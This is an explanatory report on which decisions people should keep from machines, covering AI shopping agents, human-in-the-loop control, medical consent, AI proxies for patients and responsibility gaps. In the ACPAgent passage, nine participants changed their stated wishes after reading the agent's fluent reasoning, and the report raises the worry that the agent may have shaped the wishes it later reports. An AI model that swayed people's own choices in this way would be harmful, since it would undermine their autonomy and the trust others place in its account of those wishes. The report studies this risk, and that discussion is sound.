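# Which decisions people should keep rather than hand to machines, and how this relates to meaningful human control

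## What it means to let a machine decide

Computers now make choices that only people used to make. Some ethicists ask which of those choices people should keep, even when a machine could make them, perhaps better. They include minor choices, such as which blender to buy, and grave ones, such as whom to shoot in a war.

Delegation means giving another agent the power to choose among options on one's behalf. A reserved decision is one that a rule or a moral reason keeps with people, regardless of what machines can do. Many people would reserve decisions about prison sentences, but hardly anyone would reserve the timing of a traffic light. Meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over weapons, is control strong enough that a machine's conduct responds to human reasons and identifiable people are responsible for it. Reserving a decision and controlling a machine are different ways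 of keeping people in charge, though they are easily confused.

### Ability and power

*Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), by the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor, distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means arriving at a choice by any means, so someone who picks a card for a magician has made a decision. In the broad sense, the decider also investigates the possible courses of action, weighs them and selects one on that basis.

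Moor used Arthur Samuel's checkers program to argue that computers can decide in the broad sense, and not only in the narrow sense in which a coin toss decides. Samuel estimated that a complete search of the game would involve about 10^40 choices of moves, so the program looked only a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial whose terms stood for features of the board. It adjusted the weights on those terms over many games, some of them against itself, and later beat a human champion. A person could choose moves by the same method, only more slowly, and nobody would deny that the person was deciding.

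Moor also argued that deciding need not be conscious, since people choose their clothes without knowing why and drive through heavy traffic while thinking about something else. This seems right about the meaning of "decide", but it doesn't address the separate worry that some decisions, such as how to sentence a defendant, deserve a conscious decider.

The more useful distinction here is between the ability to decide and the power to decide. Ability is competence, while power, in Moor's account, comes from being in the right situation and having the authority. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power to make them. Moor used this distinction to answer the objection that computers never really decide because people merely use them to decide. Voters also use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes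 them. He therefore warned that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control".

A machine can be able to make a decision without having power over the outcome. A navigation app can choose a route, but it has no power over the route as long as the driver can ignore it. Saying that "the computer decided" can also hide who held the power. Moor imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only worked out which fifth of the staff had the least seniority. Somebody else had decided to cut jobs, set the figure and made seniority the rule.

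### The steps inside one decision

The layoff case suggests taking decisions apart. Engineers who study automation have done this for their own purposes: Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) listed four kinds of function that a machine can take over, namely acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Questions about delegation need a slightly finer cut, because that list has no separate place for whoever sets the goal or whoever gives permission. Buying a television involves at least these steps:

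1. Setting the goal: the household will replace its television, and not repair the old one or spend the money on a holiday.
2. Choosing the criteria: a ceiling on the price, a screen size, some view of how much picture quality is worth.
3. Gathering the facts: which models exist, what they cost, what buyers think of them.
4. Recommending: ranking the candidates and proposing one.
5. Authorising: giving the permission that lets money leave the account.
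6. Carrying out: placing the order, paying and arranging delivery.

A buyer can hand over any one of these steps and keep the others. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 for a limited group of American subscribers, the agent finds the product and pays for it. The user keeps the fifth step. Financial Express's *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* explains that the user can review the items and the total before approving the purchase with a fingerprint or Face ID.

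Walmart lets its customers give up the fifth step too. They can insist on approving every purchase or let an agent buy on its own up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Since late November 2026, Meta's agent, Muse, has been able to complete the checkout inside Walmart's gateway for agents without asking, provided it stays within the customer's limits, as etailment reported in *Walmart* (2026). Such an agent does more than recommend. It investigates, weighs and selects, which is deciding in Moor's broad sense, and it has the power to act on its selection.

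It is unclear how many people will use the permission. Access to the beta is by invitation, and Walmart can still require an extra approval below the limit. The Polish trade article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* reports that users must approve every purchase by default. It also cites a survey by the software firm Okta in which 31% of respondents would let an agent complete a purchase unchecked. *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*, from PYMNTS, puts the share who would let an agent buy on its own at 6%, although more than half would let one search and compare. The two figures are too far apart to rely on either. Still, the PYMNTS result shows people dividing the steps much as the list above does, since they are more willing to hand over the third than the fifth.

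People can more easily give away the early steps of a decision without noticing. In Tom's Guide's *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping*, a reporter asked Muse for a gift that would make a husband's yard work easier and gave no other requirements, which left most of the criteria to the agent. The husband already owned many of the things Muse proposed, and the reporter was glad that it paused to show the choices before buying.

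A third party can also control part of a decision by choosing the options, even if the customer approves every purchase. Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* points out that Walmart determines which products Muse can choose from, and has not disclosed how it ranks products for agents or whether any are paid placements. The order of products can matter a good deal. In the article's own test of nine AI models, the models bought an obviously fake bargain 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% of the time when it was listed anywhere else. The test did not include Muse, and without human shoppers for comparison, it cannot show that agents are easier to steer than people.

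The line between goal and means is also not fixed. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, contrasts a car that picks the route with a car that works out that its passenger wants to eat and picks the restaurant. The second car still serves the passenger's goal of eating, but most passengers have a particular restaurant in mind, and for them that restaurant is the goal. Because each goal can be a means to a broader one, "people set the goals and machines find the means" can describe nearly any arrangement if the goal is defined broadly enough.

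*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines delegation as assigning authority and responsibility along with a task, and so includes accountability for the outcome. In this report, handing over a step counts as delegation to the extent that the step involves a choice. Drawing up a shortlist involves quite a lot of choice, and looking up one price almost none. The DeepMind definition is useful mainly because it distinguishes authority from responsibility, and the two can be separated. Walmart compared its arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card, which describes the transfer of authority fairly well. Responsibility may stay with the customer. The electronics chain Best Buy treats a purchase through an agent as the customer's own, according to Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*, while American Express and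 Stripe offer some protection when an agent buys the wrong thing.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who build or regulate automated systems usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and acts. A standard set of definitions comes from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which sorted robotic weapons by how much humans are involved in firing them. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and fires by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input. People now use the terms for all kinds of software, where a person in the loop must approve each action and a person on the loop watches and can intervene.

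Engineers already had a finer scale. It goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. A revised version on PetroWiki, a reference site for oil engineers, has eight levels, and the top four concern the human's place in the loop. At the fifth level, the computer chooses an action and performs it if the human approves, so the human is in the loop. At the sixth, it performs the action unless the human disapproves, so the human is on the loop. At the eighth, it does everything autonomously.

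On the seventh rung, the computer acts and then informs the human, which fits none of the three labels well. Walmart's spending limit belongs at about this level. A customer who is not following the conversation cannot veto the purchase as it happens, but sees it afterwards and can return the television. That is probably good enough for a television. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features of a task that should govern how people delegate it, and they want stricter safeguards for a financial trade or the deletion of a database. A missile strike is even harder to reverse.

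The labels also make some arrangements sound more supervised than they are. Human Rights Watch counted certain on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the operator might as well have been absent. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer and supporter of such weapons, who wrote that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) grants that the loop is an appealing image because it simplifies the relation between people and automated processes, but finds it suspiciously comforting to be able to place oneself in or on the loop.

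A person's place in the loop can also change over time. The AI company Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that newcomers let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while more experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, though The Decoder judged the increase modest. These users had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, mostly by getting used to the tool.

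Even a firm place in the loop gives a person control over only the fifth of the six steps. A shopper who approves a television is in the loop by any definition, even if a retailer chose the shortlist and an agent guessed the criteria.

### How the question arose

In the 1970s the argument was largely about whether computers should fill certain roles at all. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum held that they should not do the work of judges or psychiatrists, and Moor wrote partly to answer him. Moor was also concerned with a more pressing case, because computers already made part of the decision whether to launch nuclear missiles.

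The question entered diplomacy through weapons. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty banning weapons that could select and engage targets without human intervention. In April 2013, *Killer Robots*, a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, called for a positive legal obligation to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. According to Human Rights Watch, the weapons have been under international debate since that year. A ban prohibits machines from doing something, whereas an obligation of control specifies what people must be able to do and leaves open how much of the work the machine does.

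Principles for AI in general followed, including the 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. Under one of these, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", to serve objectives that humans have chosen. A year later a European group, AI4People, proposed the decide-to-delegate rule, under which people also keep the power to take decisions back. When Conn asked researchers about the Asilomar principle, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene found it hard to see what would violate it, because people make AI systems and so have in some sense delegated whatever those systems decide. He took the principle to mean that people should delegate more deliberately than that. Nobody needs to choose where a walking robot puts each foot, but somebody should have chosen to leave that to the robot.

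Greene had a harder problem with open-ended tasks, asking "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" A manager who tells an employee to fix something does not add that the employee must not murder anybody or spend all the company's money on it, because the employee already knows. Shopping agents have since provided some small-scale evidence for this worry. Realtid describes a Visa test in which 22 AI models failed about 43% of their shopping tasks, and in more than half of the failures the agent bought something that did not meet the user's requirements. A spending limit caps the money lost to such a mistake but does not make the mistake less likely.

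Agents so far account for only 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions, according to an estimate by the consultancy Bain that Realtid cites. But a shop account can now include a setting that lets an agent buy without asking. Whoever chooses that setting has to answer questions that weapons treaties and AI principles raise on a larger scale, namely what a person gives up by delegating, which decisions people should keep, and what control over the rest requires. Walmart has partly answered the second question for its customers by barring agents from adding or changing a payment method, whatever limit the customer sets.

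## Medical consent compared with willing delegation

Asking patients for permission is a long-established practice in medicine, and writers on AI have borrowed from the ethics behind it. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, reviewed six sets of AI principles and found that four principles from bioethics covered most of their content: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and be just. They added a fifth, explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is accountable for it.

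They thought that autonomy worked differently in the two fields. Patients have a right to decide about their own treatment, and in their account patients usually lose that autonomy involuntarily, through a loss of mental capacity. People who adopt AI "willingly cede" some of their decision-making power, so respecting their autonomy means balancing the power they keep against the power they delegate.

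Floridi and colleagues argue that people should always keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. They call this the "decide-to-delegate" rule, or "meta-autonomy". People may hand over a decision when a reason such as efficacy outweighs the loss of control, but they should be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot and fly the plane.

The rule doesn't depend on the contrast with medicine. *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, a 2018 preprint by Cowls and Floridi, included the sentence about patients who lack capacity. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) left that sentence out but kept the rule and the phrase "willingly cede". They gave no reason for the cut, which may have been only to save space. But the contrast was weak, because it compared an exception in medicine with the normal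 case in AI. Most patients can decide for themselves, and a patient in a coma hasn't chosen to "surrender" anything. It would be fairer to compare a competent patient who agrees to treatment with a user who hands over a decision.

### What informed consent consists of

Informed consent is a competent person's voluntary and informed permission for something to be done to them. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, report wide agreement on five elements:

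- Capacity (or competence): the patient is able to understand the proposal and decide about it.
- Disclosure: the professional explains what will happen.
- Understanding: the patient takes the explanation in.
- Voluntariness: nobody else controls the choice.
- Consent: the patient says yes, or in the stronger version authorises the procedure.

Faden and Beauchamp regarded this list as a fair guide to hospital rules but a poor definition of informed consent. In their view, a patient gives informed consent by intentionally authorising the procedure, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. A surgeon who needs an operation she performs every week can therefore give informed consent without any disclosure.

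To authorise is to use one's own authority to give somebody else the right to act, and to accept some responsibility for what they then do. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders, like a child who submits to punishment by the school principal, goes along with the treatment without authorising it. People can authorise narrowly, for one carefully described procedure, or broadly, by laying down general guidelines.

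Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* gives a longer list by Beauchamp and Childress, which separates the doctor's recommendation, the patient's decision in favour of a plan and the patient's authorisation of it. These correspond quite closely to the later steps in buying a television. But a consenting patient is supposed to both decide and authorise, while a shopper with an AI agent may do only one of these, or neither.

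Consent can also mean permission that is valid under an institution's rules. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a 19-year-old who gives a kidney to her injured twin after careful thought, in a state where the age of consent for surgery is 21. She has authorised the operation autonomously, but her consent has no legal effect. The opposite case, in which a signature satisfies the rules even though the patient has understood very little, is more common. Health professionals sometimes talk of "consenting the patient" when they mean getting a signature.

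Software permissions have the same two senses. Someone who ticks a box to let an agent spend money has given a permission that the shop will honour. Whether they have *willingly ceded* the decision depends on what they understood and intended, and the tick is only weak evidence of that.

The public doesn't always distinguish consent from delegation either. Faden and Beauchamp cite a survey that asked Americans what "informed consent" meant to them. One of the most popular answers was that patients agree to let the doctor do whatever is necessary or best, which is a reasonable description of delegation. Another 21% said they had no understanding of the term. Faden and Beauchamp found these answers discouraging.

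### An operation and an insulin pump

Suppose a woman with diabetes has her gallbladder removed, and later starts using an automated insulin pump. A sensor under her skin measures her glucose every few minutes, a program works out how much insulin she needs, and the pump delivers it. She may still have to tell the program when she eats, but nobody approves each dose.

| | The operation | The pump |
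|---|---|---|
| What she gives | She waives her claim not to be cut | She confers a power to choose doses |
| Scope | One described procedure | A whole class of decisions, within set limits |
| Timing | Shortly before a single event | Before thousands of decisions whose details nobody knows yet |
| Information she needs | What the surgeon will do, the risks, the alternatives | How well the program chooses, and when it tends to go wrong |
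| Effects on others | Few | Few, unless a bad dose makes her faint while driving |
| Withdrawal | Until the anaesthetic takes hold | At any time, but only for later doses |

In the first row, a claim is a right that other people do, or refrain from doing, something. Waiving a claim makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person who holds it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes consent this way, as permitting acts that would otherwise be rights violations. The surgeon has a waiver for the gallbladder, so she may not decide to take out something else during the operation. A power is the ability to change what is permitted, required or settled. The pump has a power over doses, so its selection settles the dose, provided it stays within its limits.

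This distinction between consent and delegation is helpful but not sharp. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, authorising always transfers some authority. The surgeon decides where to cut, which instruments to use and how to deal with unexpected bleeding, and the patient has probably never thought about any of these choices. So consent to an operation includes a fair amount of delegation. The pump also needs consent, because it puts a tube and a drug into the patient's body. The two cases differ in how much the authorised party chooses, and in whether the patient has settled the main question, such as whether to remove the gallbladder, before handing over the rest.

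Responsibility is harder to assign with the pump. Faden and Beauchamp hold that someone who authorises an act bears some or all of the responsibility for its consequences, provided the other party carries it out without negligence. Unlike a surgeon, a pump cannot be negligent or take a share of the responsibility, so any share that doesn't belong to the user has to go to the manufacturer, the prescribing doctor or some other person.

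It is also unclear how much a person should know before delegating. Floridi and colleagues hold that "our 'decision about who should decide'" must rest on knowledge of how the AI would act in our place. A surgeon can describe an operation in a few minutes, but it is harder to describe how a program will behave over the next year in conditions that neither its user nor its maker has foreseen.

Medical practice suggests that the standard need not be impossibly high. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from judging disclosure by what doctors conventionally tell patients. Two other standards are based on what a reasonable patient, or the particular patient, would find pertinent. People can also validly consent to a treatment before all its side effects are known, so long as the ignorance comes from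 the early state of the science and not from concealment. By analogy, the woman with the pump needs to know that a sensor can misread, what the pump does when that happens, and what she should do, but she doesn't need to understand the pump's code.

Medical consent also bears on withdrawal. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. His refusal isn't informed, so it isn't fully autonomous, but doctors still may not operate on him by force. One possible lesson, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a person's "no" to an intervention in their body often counts even when they couldn't give a valid "yes".

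If that is right, taking a decision back should require less than handing it over. The user of a pump should be able to turn it off without first proving that she understands what it was doing. A system with an override therefore wouldn't satisfy the decide-to-delegate rule if it accepted only well-justified overrides. But once the pump is off, she has to work out doses herself, which she may no longer do very well.

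### How patients already delegate

The operation is a convenient example of consent because the patient decides a definite question. Much of medicine is less clear-cut and includes most of the forms of delegation that people now use with machines.

Many patients would rather not hear about upsetting risks that they can do little about, and some would like the medical team, or a village elder, to make key decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beauchamp and Childress respond that informed consent is a patient's right, not a duty, so patients should be able to waive it autonomously. The entry calls one mild version a "waiveable waiver", in which the patient asks the doctor to decide until the patient asks for control back. This is almost the same as the decide-to-delegate rule, except that the patient delegates to a doctor rather than a machine.

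It is less clear how far such a waiver may go. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could, in an uncommon case, authorise a physician to make *all* decisions about treatment, and they count this as informed consent to the arrangement. Bioethicists generally discourage this and press patients to decide as questions come up. It is hard to respect people's autonomy by forcing them to make decisions they don't want to make, but someone who hands over every decision at the start can't know what they are agreeing to.

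Consent to medical research is a middle case. Since 2018, American federal regulations have let people who give blood for one study authorise its use in future studies without fresh consent each time. The donor knows the general kind of research her blood may be used for, but not the particular studies. She is in a similar position to the woman with the pump, except that researchers may use her blood for decades and she may never hear about it.

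Patients can also delegate decisions before they lose capacity. They can appoint a proxy to decide for them later, or write an advance directive listing the treatments they want or refuse. The usual justification, which the chapter *Consent for others* calls the "extension view", is that a person's authority over their own life extends to their future self. Even when a patient has left no directive, a surrogate can follow the standard of substituted judgment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* defines as reconstructing what the patient would have wanted if able to decide.

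A patient can lose capacity involuntarily and still have delegated willingly. For example, a woman who appoints her sister as proxy before having a stroke has chosen who will decide for her afterwards. AI4People's contrast between involuntary loss of capacity and willing delegation leaves out such patients, although they are the closest medical parallel to people who let a machine decide.

Capacity also comes in degrees. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) argue in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that people whose capacity for self-determination is reduced by age or disability keep a right to take part in governing their own lives. A patient with early dementia may be unable to compare two cancer treatments but still able to say that she hates hospitals. A good proxy would keep listening to her after a doctor declared her incompetent.

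### Machines as proxies for patients

A machine could fill all or part of the proxy's role in at least two ways. A preference predictor is a statistical model that estimates what an incapacitated patient would choose, for example from the choices of similar people. An advance-care agent learns from the patient directly, while the patient can still answer questions.

A patient's own agent and a hospital's predictor differ morally as well as technically. A patient who trains an agent and asks it to speak for her has delegated decisions to it, whereas a hospital could run a predictor on somebody who has never heard of it. The prediction might be accurate and might well help a surrogate apply substituted judgment, but in Moor's terms accuracy is only an ability and doesn't give the predictor the power to decide.

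Part of the case for machine proxies is that human ones are often wrong or unavailable. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which proxies misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. In the paper's own study of 15 people in Singapore, six could not name a trusted proxy.

Each workshop participant trained ACPAgent, a prototype built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants, all at least 40 years old, entered the activities they valued, their goals for care, and how much pain or cost they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and said in each whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). They saw the agent's recommendation and the reasons for it only after answering. Their feedback went into the agent's instructions for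 the next scenario.

Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (87%), but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the agent's reasons. The agent therefore matched the choice people made on their own in only 56 cases (75%). Ignoring all personal information and giving everyone the majority's answer to each scenario would have matched 53. That comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, since nobody knows the majority's answer beforehand, and the sample is tiny. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might do better. Still, the study gives little reason to think that the agent had learned what made each participant different.

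The nine changes of mind are arguably the more interesting finding. Sim and colleagues suggest that the detailed reasoning could work as a "reflective mirror", and these people may have seen something they had missed. They may also have given up their own view because the argument was fluent. A patient who is awake can come back the next day and disagree. But if the agent has influenced the wishes it later reports, nobody will be able to tell that influence from the patient's own view once the patient is unconscious.

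Some participants wanted such an agent to help them work out their values or learn about hard choices before they arise. Others pictured a legal proxy that would defend their wishes if relatives quarrelled, or an agent that acts with a human's sign-off. The first two uses involve little delegation, because the patient still decides. With a legal proxy, the patient hands over the choice itself, or at least the interpretation of old instructions in a situation they may not cover.

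Medical proxies fit awkwardly with the decide-to-delegate rule, which requires that any delegation stay overridable, because a proxy's power typically begins when the patient can no longer override anything. This is true of human proxies too, and medicine accepts it partly because other people can step in. In Singapore, for instance, doctors don't have to follow an appointed proxy's instructions about resuscitation, and must consider the patient's best interests. An AI proxy with human sign-off would work in much the same way. Whether it satisfies the rule depends on whether "humans should always retain the power" means that some human should or that the patient should.

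Another worry is that nobody can settle these questions in advance. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, wrote that no legal instrument can replace "wise and loving choices, made on the spot". The Council was writing about documents, and part of its objection doesn't apply to an AI agent, which can respond to the precise dilemma when it arises. The part about love still applies, because the Council valued proxies as loved ones who rightly bear the burden of deciding. For patients who share that view, a more accurate machine would be no substitute. Patients with no such person to appoint may reasonably see it differently.

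### People who never agreed

In the cases discussed so far, the person who delegates a decision is also the person it affects, but often they are different people. Floridi and colleagues themselves mention automated decisions about parole and creditworthiness, and no prisoner or loan applicant has willingly ceded anything to these systems.

The decision whether to lend was always the bank's, and the bank has delegated it, so the machine hasn't taken a decision away from the applicant. She does have a claim to decent treatment by whoever holds that power. Defenders of the arrangement can't appeal to her willingness, since nobody asked her, and critics can't simply appeal to her right to decide, since she never had one here.

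AI4People asks whether we are the patient receiving the "treatment" of AI, the doctor prescribing it, or both. Floridi and colleagues answer that we could be either, depending on the circumstances and on who "we" are. They call the situation inherently unequal, because a small fraction of humanity designs technologies that change the lives of nearly everyone else. This use of the medical analogy is better than the original contrast. It also undermines the phrase "we willingly cede", because the people who cede decisions may not be the people who live with the results. A bank can decide to have an algorithm assess all its applicants, whereas a doctor can't consent to surgery on behalf of a competent patient.

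Their remedy is mostly explicability, meaning that people should get a clear account of how a system reached a decision and know whom to hold accountable. They also recommend ways to seek redress, and they want the public to help work out which tasks nobody should delegate to AI. These measures give people grounds to object afterwards and perhaps a small share in making the rules, but they are not consent.

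That may be enough in some cases. In public health, for example, authorities change traffic regulations without asking each road user, even though the changes have large effects on who lives and dies. In research on anonymised health records, the main risk is a breach of data security, which few patients can judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that asking for their consent may protect them less than good law, good engineering and democratic decisions about the remaining risk. Credit scoring looks similar, since an applicant can't inspect the model and would have little idea what she was agreeing to.

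But this precedent depends on voters being able to remove a government that sets foolish speed limits, and they have no such power over a lender or an employer. When a private body delegates decisions about other people, democratic control can substitute for their consent only to the extent that legislators have made rules for that delegation.

Asking everyone for consent wouldn't solve the problem either. An applicant who must accept automated screening or give up on the job will probably click "accept". Philosophers call this a "no choice" situation and disagree about what it does to consent. A lack of decent alternatives can't always invalidate consent, or a very sick person could never consent to the one unpleasant drug that would save her. One proposal is that consent fails when the offer unfairly takes options away. On that test, if a company withdrew a fair human review and then asked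 applicants to agree to an automated one, their consent would be doubtful. The question also matters in law, because under the EU's data protection rules, explicit consent is one ground for automated decisions.

Some writers doubt that even ordinary users delegate very willingly. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona argue in *The forgotten human autonomy in Machine Learning* that people delegate to automated systems because they are short of time, and forget that they can take decisions back. They offer no measurements to support this diagnosis of modern life, and lack of time is also a good reason to delegate. They are more persuasive about people whose autonomy was already limited by age, illness, poverty or migration. A theory that assumes a free and well-informed user doesn't fit these people, and a useful question is whether a system gives them more say over their lives than they had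 before.

### Does the rule forbid anything?

The decide-to-delegate rule tells people to keep a power. It is less clear whether it tells them to keep any particular decision.

The closest precedent is John Stuart Mill's argument about slavery in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought society should generally let people make choices that concern only themselves, even foolish ones, but should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He argued that the reason to respect a person's choice is his liberty, which doesn't support a choice that would end his liberty for good. Mill also doubted that any contract, except one about money, should leave people no freedom at all to withdraw.

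Modern ethics and law also limit what people can hand over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the right not to become a slave as inalienable, meaning its holder can't give it up, and suggests that the right to leave a clinical trial may be too. Voters in a democracy delegate many decisions to representatives, but they can't sign away their right to vote.

The decide-to-delegate rule has the same structure. It rules out a delegation that would destroy the power to delegate differently next time, but it allows a machine to choose someone's spouse, pass a prison sentence or pick targets in a war, as long as people had an overriding reason to hand the decision over and can take it back. A person could hand over every decision in her life on these terms, because the rule protects her capacity to decide without requiring her to use it. Laitinen and Sahlgren would say that she lacked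 part of autonomy, since on their account autonomy requires exercising a capacity as well as having it.

Withdrawing a delegation also doesn't undo the decisions already made under it. A general can withdraw a machine's permission to launch missiles, but that doesn't stop a missile already in the air. Requiring every outcome to be reversible would forbid far too much, including most surgery. But if the rule requires only that people can stop the next decision, it protects people least where a single decision does the most damage.

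In another respect the rule may be too strict. A gambler might ask a betting site to lock him out for six months and to ignore him if he begs to come back. Letting him override the lock would defeat its purpose. Floridi and colleagues praise something similar, "self-nudging", as when people on a diet decide not to buy chocolate, though a dieter can always go back to the shop. The gambler's lock resembles an advance directive that binds the patient's future self, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that such directives can be perfectly autonomous. Perhaps the words "in principle" leave room for a lock that expires. Six months away from a betting site seems fine and 30 years under a machine's financial control does not, but it is hard to say where between them the limit lies.

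AI4People hints at a further limit. It seeks to protect the value of human choice "at least for significant decisions", and it allows delegation only where the reasons for it outweigh the loss of control. Both conditions assume that some decisions matter more than others, but neither specifies which ones or why. Floridi and colleagues seem to have known this, because their second recommendation calls for an assessment of which decisions should not be delegated to AI systems at all. They didn't propose a list, but wanted the public, industry and governments to make that assessment together.

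## Reasons to keep a decision even if a machine decides better

AI4People left open which decisions matter enough to keep, and why. Any answer has to address the fact that if a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person, keeping the decision with the person means accepting more mistakes, which often harm people other than those who insisted on deciding.

### The case for handing over

If a hospital's software misses fewer tumours than its radiologists do, but the hospital leaves diagnosis to the radiologists, some patients will die of tumours the software would have found. The hospital would find it hard to justify this to their families by pointing out that a human had read the scan.

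In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. It went back to human judgment, which found defective pipes far less often. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites Flint as a sign of public unease about machine decisions. He argues that when a person and a machine-learning tool can both do a task, the tool will often make fewer errors. In one study he cites, about a fifth of the domestic violence defendants whom judges released offended again, and the researchers estimated that following a machine's forecasts could halve that rate. Such estimates need some care, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

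Letting a machine decide and a person correct it is a compromise that can add mistakes as well as fix them. Huq cites several studies in which probation officers overrode a risk score and made the predictions less accurate overall. He also points to the American federal sentencing guidelines, a simple algorithm on paper, which the Supreme Court made advisory in 2005. By one estimate, differences between judges then doubled, and a defendant could get six extra months if assigned a harsh judge. The sentencing example is weaker evidence, because less consistent sentences aren't necessarily less just.

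It also matters which errors a machine avoids. Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 100 people. Sixty people in the first group will reoffend, and 20 in the second. The tool flags 60 people in the first group, 45 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 15 of them correctly. In both groups, three quarters of the people it flags will reoffend, and it flags three quarters of those who will. But it wrongly flags 15 of the 40 people who won't reoffend in the first group (38%) and only 5 of the 80 in the second (6%).

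Huq notes that no tool can equalise all the common measures of false positives at once. Human judges can't either, because the same arithmetic applies to them. Somebody has to decide which inequality is worse, and greater accuracy doesn't settle that.

The case for handing a decision to a machine is strong wherever people agree on what counts as an error. Arguably, a government that knows a tool would spare people serious harm is obliged to use it, not just permitted to, unless it has a reason to keep the decision that holds even when the machine decides better.

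### Somebody to answer for the harm

A machine that makes fewer mistakes than people still makes some, and people then want to know who is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be no good answer. Normally the maker or user of a machine is held responsible because they could foresee and control its behavior. But a machine that keeps learning in use may follow rules that neither of them wrote or could predict. If it then harms someone, it seems unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be blamed because a machine made the choice.

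The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), which shares its title with Article 36's later paper. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if it is fair to hold somebody responsible for the deaths.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, neither its programmer nor the commanding officer controls the choice, so it is unfair to hold them responsible.
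3. The weapon can't be responsible either, because nothing anyone does to it would count as punishment.
4. Therefore, it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

The conclusion holds even if the weapon kills fewer civilians than human soldiers would, because nobody could answer for some of the deaths it caused.

Critics usually attack the second premise. A general could accept, before deploying the weapon, that she will answer for whatever it does, much as a patient who authorises an operation accepts some responsibility for it. That would ensure that somebody resigns or pays compensation, but that person may not deserve blame. If an aide signed a paper accepting punishment for all the general's future crimes, it would still be unjust to punish him for them.

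The general differs from the aide, though, because she chose to deploy the weapon and knew that it might behave in ways she couldn't predict. She may be blameworthy for taking that risk with other people's lives. If so, the gap is limited to cases where the risk was reasonable and someone was harmed anyway. Such cases also arise without learning machines, as when a well-tested drug kills a patient, and people usually treat them as accidents and compensate the victims. Sparrow could reply that a death in war differs from a drug reaction because something selected the victim. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a machine's selection of a target is more like a decision, which somebody should answer for, or more like a malfunction.

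The philosopher John Danaher argues that a responsibility gap can be welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody, as when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. A doctor who has to choose may carry guilt for years and face blame from a grieving family, although no better choice existed. If a machine chooses, nobody has to bear that guilt or blame. This is a good reason to think that responsibility gaps aren't always bad, but some responsibility remains, because somebody still has to approve the rule by which the machine picks a patient. The argument also assumes that the doctor's anguish does nothing for the patient, which some philosophers deny.

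### Bearing the weight of a decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that there can be something wrong with handing a decision to a machine even when the machine is right and there is no harm to answer for. She is concerned with judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties to particular people. A defendant facing life in prison deserves a judge who understands what the sentence will do to that person's life and endorses it as her own judgment. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision.

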